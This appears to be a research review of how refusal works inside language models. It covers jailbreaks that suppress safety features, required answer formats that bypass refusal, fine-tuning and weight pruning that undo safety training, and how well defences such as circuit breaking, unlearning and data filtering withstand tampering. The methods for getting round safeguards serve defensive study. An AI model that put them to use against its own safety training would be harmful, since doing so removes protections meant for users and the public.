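Researchers first looked for features that refusal depends on. In each of five models, they picked 50 candidates that were more active on refused requests than on harmless ones. Across the models, 78 to 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when switched off individually, and switching off the most influential feature flipped 82.5% of the refusals tested.

They then compared refused requests with reframed versions that asked for the same thing and succeeded. In the clearest case, a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, suppression quadrupled and average activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9. Of the 30 features they reported across the three chat models, 20 became less active, and suppression had risen for 19 of those. The other ten became more active, so reframing doesn't weaken every feature that supports refusal.

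These activations are averages over the whole prompt, so if the reframed prompts were longer, a feature that responds to a few harmful words would have a lower average even without suppression. An experiment by Swain and Dutta avoids this problem by leaving the prompt unchanged. They amplified the features that suppress a given safety feature, up to eightfold. The safety feature's activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into compliance. Amplifying random features from the same layers lowered activation by 6% and turned 5% of refusals into compliance.

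On this evidence, a jailbreak can work by suppressing safety features, without activating any feature for harmful content. However, amplifying features to eight times their normal activity is a large change, and it could have affected the reply in other ways. It is also unclear how some of the safety features support refusal. In Qwen3-8B, the output of the highest-ranked ones points away from refusal, yet switching them off makes the model comply.

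Unlike Kwon's experiments, these point to active suppression, but of the signal for refusing rather than the harmful answer. This fits a model that answers by default and selects refusal when it detects harm. Restoring one silenced feature or weakening its suppressors rarely brought the refusal back. A refusal may therefore depend on several features, so that losing one can prevent it but restoring one isn't enough.

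### When refusal has no permitted form

If a model may reply only with a single letter, a refusal would break the rule. Epifantsev and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security with open-ended versions of the same questions. They focused on questions that Llama 3.1 8B mostly refused in the open-ended form. When they showed it the options without requiring a letter, the first word of a typical refusal had a probability of about 50%. Requiring a letter cut this to about 5%. Telling the model only that this was a multiple-choice question had much less effect, so the required answer format matters most.

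Part of the drop comes from the answer format, which permits only certain letters and so rules out the first word of a refusal. But the model's internal state also changed. At layer 11, the cosine similarity to the refusal direction was about 0.11 for the open-ended questions but only about 0.035 for their multiple-choice versions, close to the level for harmless prompts. The right letter became likely between layers 15 and 18, whereas in open-ended questions the probability of the refusal word rose gradually over many layers.

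The heads that select the letter can explain only the later part of this, because they are in layers 24 to 31 and the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11. In the earlier experiment, removing ten of them lowered the right letter's probability from 77% to about 65% and raised the refusal word's from under 1% to about 5%. Epifantsev and colleagues call this suppression of refusal, but the heads raise the scores of letters, so removing them would make every other token more likely even if the refusal word's score stayed the same. That looks more like one selected response outscoring another. In Qwen3-8B, removing the corresponding heads didn't bring refusal back.

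Requiring a one-letter answer doesn't necessarily bypass a mechanism that blocks the information itself. In the harm-pressure study, Claude 3.5 Haiku also had to pick an option, but its attention heads often failed to find the right one. Llama 3.1 8B seems to have no comparable block for these questions. In multiple-choice form, it answered questions it usually refused about as accurately as those it never refused.

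## Why can a little further training undo safety training, and what holds up better?

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also change them, and very small changes can remove refusals. In 2023, Qi and co-authors found that training chat models on a handful of harmful examples undid much of their safety training, and that even harmless training data weakened it. In 2024, Wei and co-authors traced refusal to less than 3% of a model's weights and found that removing those weights largely stopped the model from refusing. In both cases, the models kept most of their general abilities.

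*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and co-authors (2023) that fine-tuning rarely changes what a model can do. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities, and a little more training can bring a hidden ability back.

### Why a few examples are enough

A few examples are enough to undo safety training because they only have to teach the model to begin a harmful answer. Suppose safety training has cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.1%, but each later token still has a probability of about 70% once the answer has begun. Training on an example pushes each token's logit up in proportion to 1 minus the token's current probability, so the first token gets a push of 0.999 and each later one a push of about 0.3. The push towards starting to answer is also much the same in every example, while the later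 pushes differ from answer to answer.

This argument depends only on the current probabilities, which are the same whether safety training raised the score of refusing or lowered the score of answering. If safety training moved a model's log-odds of answering from 3 to −3 (from 95% to 5%), further training has to raise them by 6 to undo it in either case.

A model that never learned the content assigns low probability to the tokens that state the facts, and training it on one fact does little to teach it others. If this is right, a model's resistance to further training should depend mostly on whether it still has the ability.

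### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that produce harmful answers, as opposed to those that produce refusals. They collected harmful answers from versions of three chat models that no longer refused, and gave each weight W a score:

score = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log p(harmful answer | request)

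The slope ∂L/∂W is how fast L rises as W increases. Setting W to zero changes L by roughly minus the score. For example, a weight of 0.2 with a slope of −0.5 has a score of −0.1, so removing it raises L by about 0.1 and makes the harmful answer about 10% less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues left alone the weights with positive scores, which work against harmful answers, and the weights that mattered most for ordinary instructions.

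The remaining weights made up 0.0005 to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. When the reply began with a compliant opening, removing these weights cut Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The sign of a weight's score doesn't distinguish suppression from selection, because a weight can make a harmful answer more likely either by holding refusal down or by raising the answer itself. Some of the removed weights probably did hold refusal down, since the pruned models refused more often. In a harder test, Orgad and colleagues therefore also removed the weights that refusal depends on, so that the models couldn't fall back on refusing. On a separate set of requests, Llama's score then fell from 0.67 to 0.35. Pruned versions of Qwen2.5 with 14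 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.13 and 0.46. The text was often incoherent or repeated a single character. The reduction is real but varies between models, and for Llama it is much smaller than the first test suggests.

Different kinds of harm share many of these weights. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights they had chosen using only requests for malware, the model also produced less hate speech and adult content. The same method could not isolate factual knowledge, because removing the weights behind trivia answers damaged other abilities roughly in proportion.

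Pruned models mostly kept the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain the difference, but the researchers had to supply the start of the reply because the models otherwise often refused even to answer questions about harm. However, Llama labeled 32% of harmless requests harmful and refused 70% of innocent questions about personal finance, both up from 2%.

Fine-tuning the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers. Another model rated these answers somewhat less useful to a wrongdoer than those from an unpruned model with the same training, and some looked like instructions but lacked the substance. But 30 examples can't contain much of the knowledge in answers to hundreds of other requests, so most of it must have already been in the model. Pruning protected the models better against harmless fine-tuning, after which Llama scored 0.04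 with pruning and 0.30 without. The benefit was smaller for the larger Qwen model, which scored 0.15 with pruning and 0.22 without.

### What safety training changes underneath

If safety training added only a wrapper, the weights behind harmful answers should be equally hard to separate from other abilities before and after it. Orgad and colleagues tested this on OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies from each stage of training. For each copy, they looked for the largest cut in harmfulness that cost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions:

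| Copy saved after | Cut with a compliant opening | Cut with refusal also removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| Training on example replies | 82% | 39% |
| DPO | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After training on example replies, most of the reduction in harmful answers came from extra refusals, and the reduction was half as large when the model couldn't refuse. From DPO onwards, a small set of weights seemed to support harmful answers and little else. But a ten-point allowance is generous for a model that starts at about 45%. With a five-point limit, the last two figures in the right-hand column are 83% and 73%.

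Safety training therefore seems to affect the harmful ability as well as refusal, making the ability easier to isolate without removing it. Because the training stages always come in the same order, the comparison can't show whether DPO itself or just more training was responsible. Mistral 7B Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, provides some evidence that safety training plays a specific role. With refusal removed, the largest reduction in that model was 40%.

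Models can refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, began with three such models, which refused 16 to 48% of harmful requests. In each, they searched for a way to split the feed-forward units so that a small part alone would refuse and the rest alone would comply. The small part, less than 1% of the units, refused every request in a new set, while the rest refused none.

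A network stripped to 1% of its feed-forward units might refuse almost anything, so the perfect score means little by itself. The removal test is more informative. With the small part removed, Llama 3 8B complied with 91% of the harmful requests in another test, up from 48%. Removing random units had a much smaller effect.

Yu and colleagues then gave Llama 3 8B safety training and repeated the search at 20 successive checkpoints, each time starting from the last circuit they had found. The overlap between neighbouring circuits fell from 98% to 78%, so training gradually replaced the units involved. When they searched the same checkpoint several times from scratch, the circuits overlapped by only 26%. They take this to mean that a model can produce refusals in several ways. This seems to conflict with the removal test, in which removing one circuit ended nearly all refusals. Perhaps the units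 that the circuits share are the essential ones, or perhaps the search found a circuit whose removal leaves a model that favours compliance for other reasons.

Restricting safety training to the small circuit had clear advantages. With DPO, Llama complied with 0.6% of harmful requests from the same test, compared with 17.0% after ordinary training. When trained on example refusals, the restricted model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary one. General test scores fell by at most 1.4 points across the models. But the Llama model trained on example refusals still complied with 62% of harmful prompts from a different test, barely less than before training (64.5%). The main experiments also don't include any later attempt to undo the training, and a rule concentrated in so few units could be easier to remove.

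### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

The most systematic test of ordinary refusal training is *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026). They tampered with 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. They counted a result only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, fell by no more than a tenth. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Greater size did not protect a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

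Some defences try to disrupt the model's internal states. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model so that its internal vectors for harmful text point at right angles to their original directions, while its vectors for ordinary text stay the same. This is a form of suppression. A version of this defence barely lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU-Pro score, but the worst attack still raised the model's harmfulness score to 0.87, compared with 0.88 without the defence.

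TAR, a method that simulates tampering attacks during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the model's MMLU-Pro score had already dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Roughly 0.08 of that drop came from not following the answer format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Defences can look much better when tested against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. A defence called Booster, tuned against that attack, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or above for every defence they tuned this way. Developers have often reported that their defences survive thousands of training steps, but outside testers have needed several hundred at most to break them.

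O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking on knowledge instead of refusal, using biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Circuit breaking hid the knowledge well at first. But when they trained the model further on Wikipedia articles that were not chosen for their biology, its scores on these questions quickly recovered. The model is unlikely to have relearned the answers from those articles, so circuit breaking probably hid the knowledge without erasing it.

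Unlearning methods try to erase knowledge from a finished model. A common one, RMU, pushes the model's internal vectors for the unwanted subject towards a random direction. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how much medical text it took to undo RMU, again using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took two-thirds as much text as undoing the removal of the most medical documents from the training data, and a thirteenth as much as undoing the removal of individual medical tokens. The gap grew with model size.

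### Keeping the knowledge out

Leaving text out of the training data is the most direct way to keep a model from learning an ability that further training could revive. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a biothreat-related list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used a classifier in the final stage to let harmless documents back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

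The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, left their scores unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology. The main drawback is that a developer has to filter the data before training, so the method can't repair an existing model.

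Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, again with medicine as the unwanted subject, and removed the most medical fifth of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made some of the removed text *less* likely. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each finished model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does. For the largest models, the results were as follows, where a loss is a prediction error relative to the unfiltered model and higher is worse:

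| Method | Medical tokens needed | General text loss | Biology question loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression during training made the knowledge about 20 times as hard to acquire as filtering alone did, but it also made the model slightly worse at biology, the nearest subject it was meant to keep. In the smallest models, the knowledge was only 3 times as hard to acquire.

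Even so, 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the model's training data, and 0.10 million were enough to undo filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary, which takes little text, whereas answering specific questions about viruses requires particular facts. The models also differed in size, and medicine is a much broader subject to filter out.

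A related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines knowledge of a subject to particular weights during training, and the developer then deletes those weights. The deleted knowledge returned slowly under fine-tuning, but the model's loss on general text was slightly higher than that of a model trained on filtered data.

### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage that contained the answer to each question, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which had failed against fine-tuning, did stop models from using the passage. Models with both defenses resisted each attack on its own, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

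Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for tendencies, such as being rude or agreeing to harmful requests. Models trained on text with the toxic parts removed have not been consistently harder to corrupt, and some were easier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost anything. Filtering may have a similar limit with images. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators still produced some unsafe pictures after training on filtered data, and further training on only safe images made them produce unsafe pictures more often.

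O'Brien and colleagues tried to fill the gap with false information by adding altered scientific documents to the training data. At best this slowed relearning slightly, but it often raised scores on the biology questions, perhaps by making the model familiar with the subject's vocabulary. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a different version of this defence, in which the model gives seriously flawed answers if someone removes its refusals. In a version of Qwen3-14B with this defence, 83% of the answers had a fatal flaw. Fine-tuning on unchecked answers from an unrelated model reduced the share to 29.5%. The fine-tuned model gave fewer correct details than an undefended one, and most of its gains apparently came from the outside answers.

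### Does it matter how the rule works?

A small amount of fine-tuning undid refusal, which mostly selects a different response, as well as circuit breaking and RMU, which suppress the information behind a harmful response. But the most resistant method in Glarou and Jaggi's comparison also used suppression. In their smallest models, making medical text less likely worked better than six alternatives, four of which specified what the model should predict instead.

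Unlike RMU, this method acts while the model is still learning. Before any fine-tuning, the RMU model was worse at medical questions than the model trained with this method (its loss was 4.7 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 4.1), but it needed only a fourteenth as much text to recover. How well a safeguard hides an ability is therefore a poor guide to how long the safeguard will last. Glarou and Jaggi don't know whether their method leaves less medical knowledge in the model or arranges it so that new knowledge is harder to add.

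The number of components that carry a rule probably matters too, but mainly for attacks that remove components, since these can easily target a rule confined to a few layers. Orgad and colleagues found that removing refusal weights from just five to seven neighbouring layers stopped refusal as effectively as removing them from the whole model. Stopping harmful answers required removing weights from a range covering half the layers in Llama, and no range that short was enough in either Qwen model. Counting weights instead of layers leads to a different comparison, however, because the method they used to remove refusal removes about 2,600 times as many weights as a more selective method they also tried.

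Spreading refusal across more attention heads may help. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes switching off heads at random during safety training so that refusal doesn't depend on only a few. It reports that this made models more robust without harming their general abilities. But fine-tuning can adjust every weight at once, so an attacker doesn't have to locate the components behind refusal first. DPO reduced GPT-2's toxicity through changes spread over nearly every neuron, yet the model kept the ability to produce toxic text.

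Current evidence suggests that resistance to fine-tuning depends mostly on whether the model has the harmful ability, and that whether it follows rules by suppression or selection matters little by itself. It is less clear how much the number of components that produce refusals matters, because none of these studies varied it while holding the model's knowledge fixed. A direct test would train the same base model to refuse through a few attention heads or through many, then compare how much harmful fine-tuning each version withstands.
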